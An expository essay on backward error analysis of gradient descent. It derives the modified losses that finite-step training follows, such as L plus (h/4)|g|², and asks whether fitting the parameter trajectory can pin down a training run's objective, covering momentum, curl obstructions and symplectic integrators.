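# Modified loss functions for finite-step training, and whether predictive fit can identify the objective

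## Why might a training run's objective differ from its loss function?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes, so that it does better on a set of examples. The people training it measure how well it does with a loss function L, a formula that takes the parameters θ and returns one number, high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. An algorithm then changes θ bit by bit to reduce L(θ). For most purposes, L can reasonably be called the objective of training.

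Because the algorithm moves in finite steps, it does not follow the path of steepest descent on the loss L. If the steps are small enough, its path lies closer to the steepest-descent path of a slightly different function, called a modified loss. Since 2020, several machine-learning papers have derived modified losses for various training methods, and some describe the modified loss as what training minimizes. That description raises the questions of whether there is a single such function and whether predicting the path well is enough to make a function the objective.

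### Steps and flows

The gradient g(θ) is the vector of slopes of L at θ, one per parameter. L rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction. The Hessian H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes the curvature of L, meaning how the gradient changes as θ moves. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction.

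Gradient descent repeatedly updates the parameters θ by the rule θ → θ − h g(θ), where g is the gradient of the loss over the whole training set and h is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one example or a small random batch instead, which takes much less computation per update but is somewhat noisy. In gradient flow, the parameters move continuously rather than in steps, following dθ/dt = −g(θ).

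Theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as an idealization of gradient descent with small steps rather than as a separate algorithm. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) describes gradient descent as Euler's method, the most basic way to solve a differential equation approximately, applied to gradient flow. To compare the two, we count each step of size h as h units of time.

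Gradient descent and gradient flow differ even on a very simple loss. With one parameter θ, loss L = ½θ² and step size h = 0.5, the slope at θ is θ, so one step of gradient descent takes θ to θ − 0.5θ, which halves it. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies θ by e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The gradient descent step moves θ further because it uses the starting slope throughout, whereas the slope along the flow shrinks as θ shrinks. Shorter steps narrow the gap. Ten steps of 0.05, which take up the same total time, multiply θ by about 0.599.

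### The case for some other function

Gradient descent on L = ½θ² with step size h = 0.5, starting at θ = 1, produces the values 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the flow that passes through these values, whose position at time t is (1−h)^(t/h) times the starting value. With h = 0.5, this is gradient flow on 0.693θ², a parabola almost 40% steeper than L. L would therefore be a poor guess for someone who saw only the values and had to infer which function's gradient flow passes through them.

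Few losses are parabolas. For smooth losses in general, Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient flow on L plus a small penalty on the size of the gradient tracks gradient descent more closely than flow on L does. The error after one step is of order h³ instead of h², so halving the step cuts it about eightfold instead of fourfold. (On the parabola above, the penalty moves the predicted factor from 0.607 to 0.535.)

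With a single minimum, the two paths differ only in speed and end in the same place. Barrett and Dherin also give an example where they end in different places. Their model multiplies an input x by two parameters, a and b, and is trained to match a target y. Every pair with ab = y/x has zero loss, so the minima form a curve. From the same starting point, gradient descent with larger learning rates reached points on that curve with smaller a² + b². Flow on L cannot explain this because, as Rosca and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the learning rate h. Flow on the modified loss, which includes h, stayed closer to the actual run.

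The difference between a training run's objective and its loss function matters more for some networks than for others. In experiments with basic networks, Elkabetz and Cohen found that reducing the step size often changed the trajectory only slightly. By contrast, in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from sampled pieces of a large graph. They conclude that the objective actually optimized is the average loss on the samples plus penalties on the size of the gradient and on disagreement between batches. On the benchmark OGBN-Products, SGD reached 77.7% accuracy when it updated after every batch and 70.9% when it pooled the batches' gradients into one update. Pooling removes the disagreement penalty without changing the sampled loss, but it also means fewer updates per pass through the data,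 so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

Not everyone who finds an extra term counts it as part of the objective. In *SGD's Bias*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth (2021) derived a second drift in SGD, towards regions where the gradient varies less from batch to batch, and described it as a bias on top of the "intended" drift down the loss. One commenter, Steven Byrnes, was not convinced that noise of this sort has to produce a drift. Johnswentworth's term is different from Barrett and Dherin's, but in both cases the formulas are compatible with saying either that training minimizes a modified loss or that it minimizes L in a skewed way.

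### The predictive-fit criterion

The predictive-fit criterion defines a training process's objective as whatever function best predicts its parameter trajectory. By this criterion, L is not the objective in the parabola example, because flow on 0.693θ² passes through every iterate, while flow on ½θ² misses all of them after the start. The criterion is attractive because it turns a dispute about words into something one can measure, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having a goal to how well ascribing it predicts behaviour.

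However, the criterion is incomplete. It doesn't specify what to predict, which descriptions to compare, how to measure error, over what horizon, or how much weight to give simplicity. These choices can change which description is selected.

The obvious target for prediction is the parameter vector after each step, but at large step sizes the iterates can bounce from one side of a valley to the other while the loss still falls over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability. *Rod Flow* (2026) models gradient descent as a rod and predicts the rod's centre and half-length. It does better in this regime than gradient flow, although the gradient in large networks sometimes spikes and causes jumps that no differential equation captures. *Edge Flow* (2026) also separates the slow movement of the centre from the fast oscillation about it. A function that predicts the centre well may be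 useless for predicting which side of the valley the next iterate is on. I see no neutral reason to prefer one target, and the choice depends largely on what the prediction is for.

So far, every candidate has been a function together with its gradient flow. If the candidates are instead functions together with gradient-descent steps of size h, L fits with zero error, because the update is by definition a step of size h on L. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. Their method estimates hidden penalties by comparing actual updates with the updates that the loss alone would produce. To recover Barrett and Dherin's penalty, they had to use the gradient-flow path of L as the baseline, since the actual updates are identical to ordinary gradient-descent steps on L. The modified loss therefore fits better than L only when the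 candidates are compared as continuous flows.

Predictive fit can help identify a training run's objective only if the metric, the rule for measuring distance between parameter settings, is fixed. Steepest descent depends on this metric. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that under mild assumptions any learning rule that lowers a loss is equivalent to steepest descent on that loss under a suitable metric, which may vary across parameter space. If the metric can be chosen freely, almost any function that falls during training therefore fits perfectly. For example, if the loss is a parabola with its minimum at θ = 0, θ⁴ also fits perfectly away from the minimum. The usual choice of metric is Euclidean distance.

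Even then, the class may be too small. At step size h = 1.5, a step on ½θ² multiplies θ by −0.5, moving it past the minimum. No gradient flow on the real line can cross the minimum if it also stops there, so Rosca and colleagues let the parameters take complex values.

Papers measure error in different ways. Rudoler and colleagues minimize the average squared mismatch between gradients, while Rosca and colleagues plot the distance between predicted and actual parameters. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026), which concerns differential equations in general, compares two equations by the worst-case distance between their solutions over a set of starting points. A function that is inaccurate in only one region can have a small average error but a large worst-case error. Distance between parameters also depends on their units, so rescaling one parameter by a factor of a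 thousand can make its errors outweigh those in all the others.

How closely gradient descent follows the flow on L depends on the number of steps. In the parabola example, starting at θ = 1, the gap between them is 0.107 after one step and below 0.006 after ten, because both are nearly at zero. The ratio between them, however, grows from 1.2 to about 6.9. On the inverted parabola, L = −½θ², the gap is 0.149 after one step, and after ten steps gradient descent has reached 58 while the flow has reached 148. This illustrates a general result from Elkabetz and Cohen: on losses that curve downwards somewhere, the step size that guarantees a close match can shrink exponentially as the time horizon grows. They also argue that the paths of some common network types, started near zero, avoid the strongest downward curvature.

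The ranking of candidates can also change with the number of steps predicted. On a small network, Rosca and colleagues found that their own, more elaborate flow predicted best over a few steps but accumulated error over longer runs when the sharpness exceeded 2/h.

Unless extra detail counts against a function, a more detailed function never loses to a simpler one. Rudoler and colleagues give an example in linear regression with ten weights, where they stopped gradient descent early. Theory shows that stopping at a given step produces exactly the weights that minimize the loss plus a quadratic penalty, whose matrix has 55 free numbers. A single run supplies only ten equations, so they also fitted a penalty with ten numbers. It did not match the matrix from theory, but retraining with it instead of stopping early gave exactly the same weights. Even a penalty with one number correctly followed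 how the effect of early stopping fades as training continues. Which of the three to call "the" penalty depends on how much each extra number counts against it, and on whether it has to work for data other than that run's.

### One run, or the next step from anywhere

The criterion's wording makes that last point easy to miss. "Its parameter trajectory" could mean the path of one actual run or the path the process would take from any starting point. The second is a far stronger requirement.

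If training on the loss ½θ₁² + ½kθ₂² starts at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0, the second parameter never moves. The run is then the same for every k, so predicting it correctly cannot distinguish k = 1 from k = 100. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) gives the general rule for linear systems. One complete trajectory determines the system if and only if the starting point lies outside every smaller subspace that the dynamics cannot leave. For a randomly chosen system in which every variable influences every other, one random trajectory almost surely suffices. One random trajectory may not be enough when many of the influences are zero. An observer who can choose the starting points freely can always identify the system.

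Neural-network losses are not quadratic, so gradient flow on them is not linear, which makes the equation harder to identify from data. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether the data identify a unique equation depends on which alternatives are allowed. If any smooth function is allowed, the data must come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A training run does not meet this condition, because it follows a single path through a space with perhaps billions of dimensions and leaves nearly all of it unvisited. Restricting the alternatives to a narrower class, such as polynomials, helps but does not always guarantee a unique equation. For example, a certain solitary wave satisfies both the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a standard model of water waves, and a much simpler equation for a shape moving at constant speed.

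If a curve is a gradient-flow path of some function, its velocity gives the gradient at each point on it, and integrating its squared speed over time gives the drop in the function's value. Away from the curve, the function can vary a great deal. *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions* (Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant, 2018) extends these values and gradients to a convex function on the whole space. It also shows that a sufficiently smooth gradient-flow path of a function with a single minimum and convex level sets is, apart from its timing, a gradient-flow path of some convex function, even if the original was not convex. A training run constrains the function even less than a curve does, because it consists of separate points and the route between them is also undetermined.

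The stronger requirement is that flow on the candidate function for time h takes every starting point θ in some region to θ − h g(θ). We can test this without running training from every point, because the update rule gives the next step from anywhere. For the parabola, 0.693θ² meets the requirement at every θ, positive or negative. This requirement also makes more sense if the objective is supposed to belong to the training process rather than to one run, since the process also determines what would happen from starting points nobody used.

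To identify an objective, the criterion should pick out exactly one function, up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding it leaves the function's gradient, and so its flow, unchanged. Any other tie would matter, because two functions that predict equally well could have different minima or rank parameter settings differently in places the run never reached. It is also possible that no function's gradient flow reproduces the steps.

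## How is a modified loss worked out, order by order?

Backward error analysis constructs, one power of h at a time, a flow that carries θ to θ − h g(θ) in time h. Numerical analysts developed it to study programs that solve differential equations in finite steps. They look for a slightly different equation that the program's output does solve, instead of measuring how far the output lies from the true solution. *Asymptotic expansions and backward analysis for numerical integrators* (Hairer and Lubich, 2000) traces the idea to numerical linear algebra. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow, so everything known about Euler's method applies to it.

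### Matching one step

Suppose the flow we are looking for obeys

dθ/dt = −g(θ) + h f₁(θ) + h² f₂(θ) + …

Each of f₁, f₂ and so on is an unknown vector field, meaning a rule that assigns a velocity to every point θ. None of them depends on h. To find where this flow has got to after time h, we expand its position as a Taylor series:

θ(h) = θ + h θ′ + (h²/2) θ″ + (h³/6) θ‴ + …

Here θ′, θ″ and θ‴ are the time derivatives at the start of the step. The first of them, θ′, is the right-hand side of the flow equation. The second, θ″, is the rate at which the velocity changes as the point moves. To lowest order the velocity is −g, and a point moving at velocity −g sees −g change at the rate Hg. Substituting these in gives

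θ(h) = θ − h g + h² (f₁ + ½Hg) + terms in h³ and above.

The gradient-descent step is θ − h g, which has no h² term. The two therefore agree through order h² only if the bracket is zero, so f₁ = −½Hg.

The later corrections come out in the same way. With f₁ known, we collect everything multiplied by h³, which includes f₂ by itself plus various products of g, H and f₁, and choose f₂ to make the sum zero. Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, calls the construction straightforward, and it is, although the algebra soon gets long. Every order brings in exactly one new unknown, so Hairer and Lubich can say that the corrections are uniquely determined. (This makes the series unique. Whether only one function can fit the steps is a separate matter.)

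We only have to match one step because the flow equation does not depend on time or the starting point. If the flow reproduces a step from every θ, it also reproduces the next step, and so the whole run. Numerical analysts also describe the error another way, by keeping the original equation and adding corrections to its solution. Hairer and Lubich show that the two approaches agree as infinite series, but that truncating the corrections to the solution destroys this step-to-step consistency. Correcting the solution also gives no corrected equation from which to derive a loss.

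### The first correction as a gradient

So far f₁ is just a velocity field. To see that it comes from a function, take |g|², the sum of the squared slopes. Its derivative with respect to the parameter θᵢ is 2 Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ gⱼ, because Hᵢⱼ is the derivative of gⱼ with respect to θᵢ. In other words ∇|g|² = 2Hg, and therefore f₁ = −¼∇|g|². The flow becomes

dθ/dt = −∇( L + (h/4)|g|² ) + terms in h² and above,

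which is gradient flow on the modified loss L + (h/4)|g|².

Barrett and Dherin, whom machine-learning papers usually cite for this result, were not quite the first to apply it to training. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) also credits a 2017 paper by Li, Tai and E and a 2019 paper by Feng and colleagues.

There is a shortcut for finding only this term. *Learning the identity* (2026) starts from gradient flow on L + hR, where R is an unknown penalty, and finds that the h² terms cancel when ∇R = ½Hg, which gives R = ¼|g|². The shortcut assumes that the correction is a gradient, but the general method does not. For any update θ → θ + hV(θ), *Rod Flow* gives the first correction as −½V′V, where V′ is the matrix of derivatives of V.

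In an example from Kunin and colleagues, V pushes a point in the plane at right angles to its position, so the flow goes round in a circle. No loss could generate this update. Finite steps spiral outwards because each one leaves the circle along a tangent. With h = 0.1, a step multiplies the distance from the centre by √1.01, or 1.00499. The formula gives an outward correction of ½θ. Over the same time, the corrected flow multiplies the distance by 1.00501, while the uncorrected flow leaves it unchanged.

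Momentum takes more work because each update uses a running sum of past gradients, in which the gradient from k steps ago is weighted by βᵏ. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, first remove this memory. They show that, once the run has settled down, momentum is approximately plain gradient descent with step size h/(1−β) on L + hβ/(2(1−β)²)|g|². Passing from those steps to a flow then adds the usual quarter of the step size times |g|². The total penalty has the same form as without momentum, but at the common setting β = 0.9, the memory contributes 45h|g|² and the finite steps contribute only 2.5h|g|².

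### The second correction

Collecting the h³ terms for gradient descent gives

f₂ = −( ⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g,g] ).

H²g is the Hessian applied twice to the gradient. ∇³L is the array of third derivatives of L. Combining it with g twice gives the vector ∇³L[g,g], whose i-th entry is the sum over j and k of (∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ) gⱼgₖ. This vector is also the derivative of H along g, multiplied by g.

The θ″ term in the Taylor series contributes ½H²g + ¼∇³L[g,g], and the θ‴ term subtracts ⅙H²g + ⅙∇³L[g,g]. This leaves ⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g,g], which f₂ has to cancel. Unlike f₁, f₂ is generally not the gradient of any function when there is more than one parameter.

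The third-derivative term is zero on a parabola, so checking it requires another loss. Hairer and Lubich use the equation dy/dt = y², which is gradient flow on L = −y³/3. The first three derivatives of L are −y², −2y and −2. The formulas give f₁ = −y³ and f₂ = (4/3)y⁴ + (1/6)y⁴ = (3/2)y⁴, matching the series Hairer and Lubich obtained by computer algebra. With h = 0.1, gradient descent takes y = 1 to exactly 1.1. Flow on L reaches 1.1111 in the same time. Adding f₁ changes this to 1.0983, slightly too low, and also adding f₂ gives 1.1003.

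The difference on this loss grows over many steps. Starting from 1, gradient flow on L reaches infinity at time 1, while gradient descent stays finite because each step adds a finite amount. Hairer and Lubich found that, at h = 0.02, truncations of the corrected equation followed the iterates closely beyond time 1, where the original flow no longer exists.

The process can continue past f₂, but it takes more work. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) gives a formula for every correction in terms of the earlier ones. The n-th correction contains derivatives of L up to order n + 1. For a network with millions of parameters, the full array of third derivatives is already far too big to write down, which is one reason most applications use only f₁.

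### How much error remains

If we keep n corrections, the flow misses the next iterate by an amount of order hⁿ⁺². Adding f₂ therefore improves the error of the first modified loss from order h³ to order h⁴. Hairer states this for one-step methods in general, as a bound of a constant times hⁿ⁺². The constant does not depend on h, but it does depend on n and on the size of the derivatives near the starting point. The order therefore describes how the error shrinks as h goes to zero, but does not alone guarantee that the error is small at the step size used in training.

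Miyagawa also identifies the leading part of the error, which is the first correction left out. After one step, the position reached by the flow with n corrections minus that reached by gradient descent is −hⁿ⁺²fₙ₊₁, plus smaller terms. For flow on L, the leading term is ½h²Hg. This term is large where the loss is both steep and strongly curved along the gradient. It vanishes where Hg = 0, because the gradient then stays constant, to first order, as θ moves along it.

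Training for a fixed time T takes T/h steps, so one-step errors of order hⁿ⁺² accumulate to a total error of order hⁿ⁺¹. Cattaneo and Shigida prove bounds of this kind for momentum, at any finite order. Miyagawa's conditions on the step size show the gain from the first correction. For flow on L to stay within a distance ε of gradient descent for k steps, h must be below roughly the square root of ε/k. With the first correction, the limit is roughly the cube root of ε/k. If ε/k is one in a million, these limits are h = 0.001 and h = 0.01, ignoring constants.

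### A parabola to all orders

For L = ½λθ² we can find every correction at once. Gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − hλ at each step. A flow dθ/dt = −aθ multiplies it by e^(−ah) in the same time. The two are equal when a = −log(1−hλ)/h, where log is the natural logarithm. Expanding the logarithm gives

a = λ ( 1 + hλ/2 + (hλ)²/3 + (hλ)³/4 + … ).

The modified loss is therefore ½λθ² times the series in brackets. For positive λ, the series sums to −log(1−hλ)/(hλ) when hλ is below 1 and diverges when hλ is above 1.

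The table uses hλ = 0.5, as in the earlier example with λ = 1. The last column is Miyagawa's leading term, which here equals (hλ)ⁿ⁺²/(n+2) at θ = 1.

| Corrections kept | Multiplier on L | One-step factor | Error | Error predicted by the first omitted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flow on L) | 1 | 0.607 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| One | 1.250 | 0.535 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Two | 1.333 | 0.513 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
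| Three | 1.365 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| All | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Each correction cuts the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the first omitted term matches the remaining error to within about 20%. Halving the step size, so that hλ = 0.25, cuts the errors in the first three rows by factors of 3.7, 7.3 and 14.6. These are close to the factors of 4, 8 and 16 expected for very small steps when the errors are of order h², h³ and h⁴.

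On a quadratic such as the parabola, all third and higher derivatives are zero, so the n-th correction is just a multiple of Hⁿg. By the series above, the multiple is −1/(n+1). Rosca and colleagues proved by induction that the n-th correction for every smooth loss contains this same multiple of Hⁿg, alongside terms that involve higher derivatives. The ½ in f₁ and the ⅓ in f₂ are the first two cases.

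With several parameters, a quadratic loss has a different curvature λ in each eigenvector direction of H, and each direction gets its own multiplier, which can change the shape of the path as well as the speed. For example, suppose L = ½(0.1)θ₁² + ½θ₂² and h = 0.5, starting from (1, 1). The multiplier is 1.026 in the shallow direction and 1.386 in the steep one. Flow on L follows the curve θ₂ = θ₁¹⁰, but the gradient descent iterates lie on a curve with exponent 13.5, so gradient descent shrinks θ₂ faster relative to θ₁ than the flow does. Flow on the loss with only the first correction has an exponent of 12.2.

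### What the first correction penalises

The term (h/4)|g|² is large where L is steep. Barrett and Dherin picture L as a landscape above the space of parameters, where |g| is the slope of the ground and the modified loss is the height plus h/4 times the slope squared. They write the coefficient as hm/4, where m is the number of parameters. This factor of m doesn't make the penalty stronger in larger networks, because they multiply the coefficient by the mean of the squared components of g instead of their sum, so the m cancels.

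The penalty is never negative and is zero wherever g is zero, so every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss, and every global minimum remains global. As Barrett and Dherin point out, the penalty therefore does not help gradient descent escape local minima.

However, it can create stationary points that L does not have. The gradient of the modified loss is g + (h/2)Hg, which can be zero where g is nonzero if L has curvature exactly −2/h along g. This happens on L = −y³/3 with h = 0.02. The modified loss, −y³/3 + 0.005y⁴, has a minimum at y = 50, where the flow with one correction would stop. Gradient descent steps from y = 50 to y = 100, so training does not necessarily stop at a minimum of a truncated modified loss.

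Where the curvature is gentler than that, the correction multiplies the flow's speed in each eigenvector direction by 1 + hλ/2, so the flow speeds up where L curves upwards and slows down where L curves downwards. Gradient descent differs from flow on L in the same way, running ahead in a valley, as on the parabola, and falling behind near a hilltop, where the slope grows during the step.

The effect on where training ends up is clearer in the previous section's model, which multiplies an input x by two parameters a and b. Write r for the error y − abx. Flow on L leaves a² − b² unchanged. A gradient-descent step multiplies it by exactly 1 − h²x²r². Flow on the modified loss multiplies it by approximately e^(−h²x²r²), which agrees with the exact factor up to terms in h³. On the curve of minima the product ab is fixed, so a smaller gap between a² and b² means a smaller a² + b². This is the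 drift that Barrett and Dherin saw at larger learning rates. The drift stops when r reaches zero, because the penalty acts only while some error remains.

Penalising steepness can make parameters larger. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs so that doubling all the weights feeding into them leaves the loss unchanged. For such weights, the gradient g is at right angles to the weight vector θ. By Pythagoras, every gradient-descent step then increases |θ|² by h²|g|², whereas flow on L would keep it constant. Kunin and colleagues show that flow on the modified loss increases |θ|² at the rate h|g|², which matches the increase of h²|g|² per step to leading order. The weights grow because doubling them halves the gradient, which reduces the penalty.

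Barrett and Dherin also expect the penalty to steer training towards flatter minima, where the loss rises slowly on all sides. This is a prediction about the cumulative effect of many steps and does not follow from the formula alone, since |g|² is zero at both sharp and flat minima. They mention that the prediction has to fail for a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, which has a ring of equally flat minima.

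## Does a modified loss exist at every order?

A modified loss does not generally exist at every order. The matching procedure always produces another correction, so gradient descent has a modified flow at every order, but from the second correction onwards that flow is usually not the gradient flow of any function.

### The symmetry test

If a vector field F is the gradient of a function U, then ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂²U/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ has the same value, and the Jacobian of F is symmetric. In a region without holes, a symmetric Jacobian also guarantees that U exists, and we can recover it by integrating F along any path from a fixed starting point. With two parameters, symmetry only requires ∂F₂/∂θ₁ and ∂F₁/∂θ₂ to be equal, and the difference between them is the curl.

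The fields −g and f₁ pass the test, since we already have the functions they come from. The second correction is f₂ = −(⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g,g]), and the obvious function to try is gᵀHg, which is the curvature of L along the gradient multiplied by |g|². Its gradient is

∇(gᵀHg) = 2H²g + ∇³L[g,g].

Differentiating each g gives one H²g, and differentiating H gives the third-derivative term. Any multiple of this gradient has the two terms in the ratio 2:1, but f₂ has them in the ratio 4:1. Taking out as much of the gradient as the third-derivative term allows leaves a remainder:

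⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g,g] = (1/12)∇(gᵀHg) + (1/6)H²g.

So f₂ is a gradient only if H²g is. The Jacobian of H²g is H³ + ∇³L[Hg] + HM, where M = ∇³L[g]. The first two terms are always symmetric. H and M are each symmetric, so HM is symmetric only when they commute (HM = MH).

M is the rate at which the Hessian H changes as θ moves along g. When H has distinct eigenvalues, it commutes with M if and only if its eigenvectors keep their directions, to first order, during that movement. The eigenvalues may change freely. If the eigenvectors rotate to first order, no second-order modified loss exists.

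The bracket ⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g,g] has nonzero curl for the loss L = ½x² + ½xy². At the point (1, 1), the gradient is (1.5, 1), all four entries of H are 1, and M has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1.5). The off-diagonal entries of HM are 2.5 and 1, so the curl has size (2.5 − 1)/6 = 0.25. Differentiating the bracket directly gives the same answer. Its first component changes with y at the rate 3.167 and its second changes with x at the rate 2.917, a difference of 0.25.

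We can try to construct the missing function by integrating the bracket along a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The result is 0.938 if the path follows x first and then y, but 1.014 if it follows y first, and no function can have both values at (1, 1). The difference is multiplied by h² in the modified loss, so at h = 0.1 it is less than 0.001, compared with a loss of 1 at that point.

### Losses that pass

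A loss with a single parameter always passes, because every continuous field in one dimension is the derivative of some function. Quadratic losses pass because M is zero. Separable losses, which are sums of one-parameter terms, pass because gradient descent updates each parameter independently. So do losses that become separable after a rotation of the axes. Losses that depend only on the distance from a centre, including the Mexican hat of the previous section, pass because by symmetry every correction points directly towards or away from the centre. In all these cases every correction is a gradient, not just the second.

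Neural networks rarely fit any of these cases. In the two-parameter model from Barrett and Dherin, with the input and target set to 1, the loss is L = ½(1 − ab)² and the curl of the bracket has size |(1 − ab)(a⁴ − b⁴)|/3. This is zero only on the curve of minima and where a = ±b, so even this small network has no second-order modified loss.

### What a function can still capture

The series of corrections is unique, so if a loss varies smoothly with h and its flow matches each step to within order h⁴, the h² term of its gradient must be −f₂. If f₂ is not a gradient, no such loss exists, and the order h³ one-step error of L + (h/4)|g|² is the best order a modified loss can achieve.

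A function can still reduce the error, in more than one way. Adding (h²/12)gᵀHg to the modified loss accounts for the whole third-derivative term and half of the H²g term. Adding (h²/6)gᵀHg accounts for all of the H²g term but doubles the third-derivative term. At (1, 1) in the example, the bracket has length 2.60, and the first choice misses it by 1.18 and the second by 0.26. The second is also exact on quadratics, but the first would do better on a loss with large third derivatives and little curvature along g. Applying the predictive-fit criterion therefore involves a tradeoff between accuracy and having a modified loss function at all. If a function is required, the best choice at this order can depend on where in parameter space the run goes.

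Letting the metric vary with position can restore a potential, but then almost any function that decreases during training fits, as described earlier.

### Steps compared with flows

Each gradient-descent step θ → θ − h g(θ) follows the negative gradient of a function, L. The step's Jacobian is the symmetric matrix I − hH, where I is the identity.

Composing steps generally breaks this symmetry. Two consecutive steps have the Jacobian (I − hH₁)(I − hH₀), where H₀ is the Hessian at the start and H₁ is the Hessian after the first step. This product is symmetric only if H₀ and H₁ commute. On the example loss with h = 0.1, starting from (1, 1), its off-diagonal entries are −0.1710 and −0.1725. Two steps of gradient descent are therefore not, in general, equivalent to one longer step on any function.

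Gradient flow over a time h behaves like very many tiny steps, so the map from its starting points to its end points generally has an asymmetric Jacobian too. To leading order, the asymmetric part is (h³/12)(HM − MH). The modified flow has to reproduce a gradient-descent step, whose Jacobian is symmetric, so it needs the curl in f₂, which contributes the same matrix with the opposite sign and cancels the asymmetry.

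### Momentum

Training with momentum gives a cleaner view of this, because there the steps themselves acquire a modified loss. A momentum run has a velocity v as well as parameters θ, and v carries the memory of past gradients. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, proved that for losses with bounded derivatives and small enough h, there is a surface in the space of pairs (θ, v) on which θ alone fixes v. A run that starts on the surface stays on it, and a run that starts elsewhere approaches it exponentially fast, with the distance shrinking by a factor close to β per step when h is very small. On the surface, the run follows gradient flow on L plus a multiple of h|g|², with a total error of order h² over a fixed time. (Cattaneo and Shigida correct a slip in the multiple.)

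In the October 2026 version of their paper, Cattaneo and Shigida prove the stronger result that every momentum update on this surface is exactly a plain gradient-descent step, of size h/(1−β), on a modified loss. Kovachki and Stuart had found the surface by repeatedly improving a guess until it stopped changing. Cattaneo and Shigida show that if the guessed correction to the velocity has a symmetric Jacobian, so does the improved one. The final correction therefore also has a symmetric Jacobian, which makes it a gradient. The modified loss has no closed formula, but for small h it has exactly the same stationary points as L. At each of them, it curves upwards in the same number of directions as L does, and likewise downwards.

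The same paper gives the flow for momentum up to the second correction and notes that the new term is "in general not a gradient". Setting β = 0 in that term recovers f₂ for plain gradient descent, with its coefficients ⅓ and 1/12. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about steps rather than flows. Removing the memory changes which loss the steps descend, and converting those steps into a flow then introduces the curl.

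The coefficients of H²g and ∇³L[g,g] in the momentum flow confirm this. Their ratio is 4(1+4β+β²) : (1+10β+β²), which is 4:1 at β = 0 and about 2.002:1 at the common setting β = 0.9, and would reach 2:1 only at β = 1. Heavy momentum does not remove the curl, even though it brings the ratio close to 2:1. If we write η for the effective step size h/(1−β) and measure time in units of η per step, the part of H²g left over after removing the gradient is (η²/6)H²g for every β, the same as for plain gradient descent with step size η. The memory adds terms in an exact 2:1 ratio, and at β = 0.9 these are large enough compared with the leftover to bring the overall ratio close to 2:1.

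If each candidate function is trained on with discrete gradient descent steps, the modified loss of Cattaneo and Shigida fits momentum exactly, at least on the invariant surface, just as L fits plain gradient descent. Under gradient flow, there is generally no function that fits either momentum or plain gradient descent beyond the first correction.

The exact result for momentum requires quite small steps. Training usually starts with v = 0, off the surface, and so never reaches it exactly. For this start, Cattaneo and Shigida prove a separate result, which also covers random batches: each update is exactly a gradient-descent step on a loss that changes from one step to the next. The result requires the curvature to stay below (1−√β)²/h everywhere. At β = 0.9 this limit is 0.0026/h, while momentum on a parabola is stable up to 3.8/h, about 1,400 times as much. Networks training at the edge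 of stability are far outside the limit. The result itself, and not only its proof, fails for some parabolas beyond the limit. On these, a run can pass through θ = 0 with some velocity left and carry on, while a run that started at θ = 0 stays there. The two runs have the same θ at the same step but different next steps, so no function of θ could generate both.

### Where the potential survives

Cattaneo and Shigida also build the step-based loss term by term, to any finite order, and their method explains the 2:1 ratio. They draw each term as a tree, with a dot for each derivative of L and a line for each sum over an index that two derivatives share. A tree that stands for a vector also has a root, a marked dot that supplies the vector's direction. Three dots in a row stand for H²g if the root is at an end and for ∇³L[g,g] if it is in the middle. With no root, they stand for the number gᵀHg.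 Taking the gradient of gᵀHg puts the root on each dot in turn, which gives H²g twice and ∇³L[g,g] once.

A series of such terms is a gradient for every loss only if each tree's coefficient, after an adjustment for mirror symmetry, stays the same wherever we put the root. The memory terms of momentum meet this condition at every order. The first correction always meets it, because a tree with two dots is the same whichever dot is the root. The flow for plain gradient descent fails it for three dots in a line, where the adjusted coefficient is 1/3 with the root at an end and 1/6 with the root in the middle.

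A similar problem arises in mechanics, but there a numerical method can conserve a modified energy. A Hamiltonian system, such as a frictionless pendulum, keeps an energy function constant as it moves. *Backward error analysis and the qualitative behaviour of stochastic optimization algorithms* (Di Giovacchino, Higham and Zygalakis, 2023) compares two ways of simulating the simplest such system, dp/dt = q and dq/dt = −p, whose energy is ½p² + ½q². Euler's method updates p and q together from their old values. The symplectic Euler method updates q first and then uses the new q to update p. Both are first-order methods, so the usual error bounds do not distinguish between them. Euler's method produces the outward spiral described in the previous section, and after 400 steps with h = 0.0375 it has about 75% more energy than at the start. The symplectic method stays within 2% of the starting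 energy because it exactly conserves a slightly different quantity, ½p² + ½q² − ½hpq.

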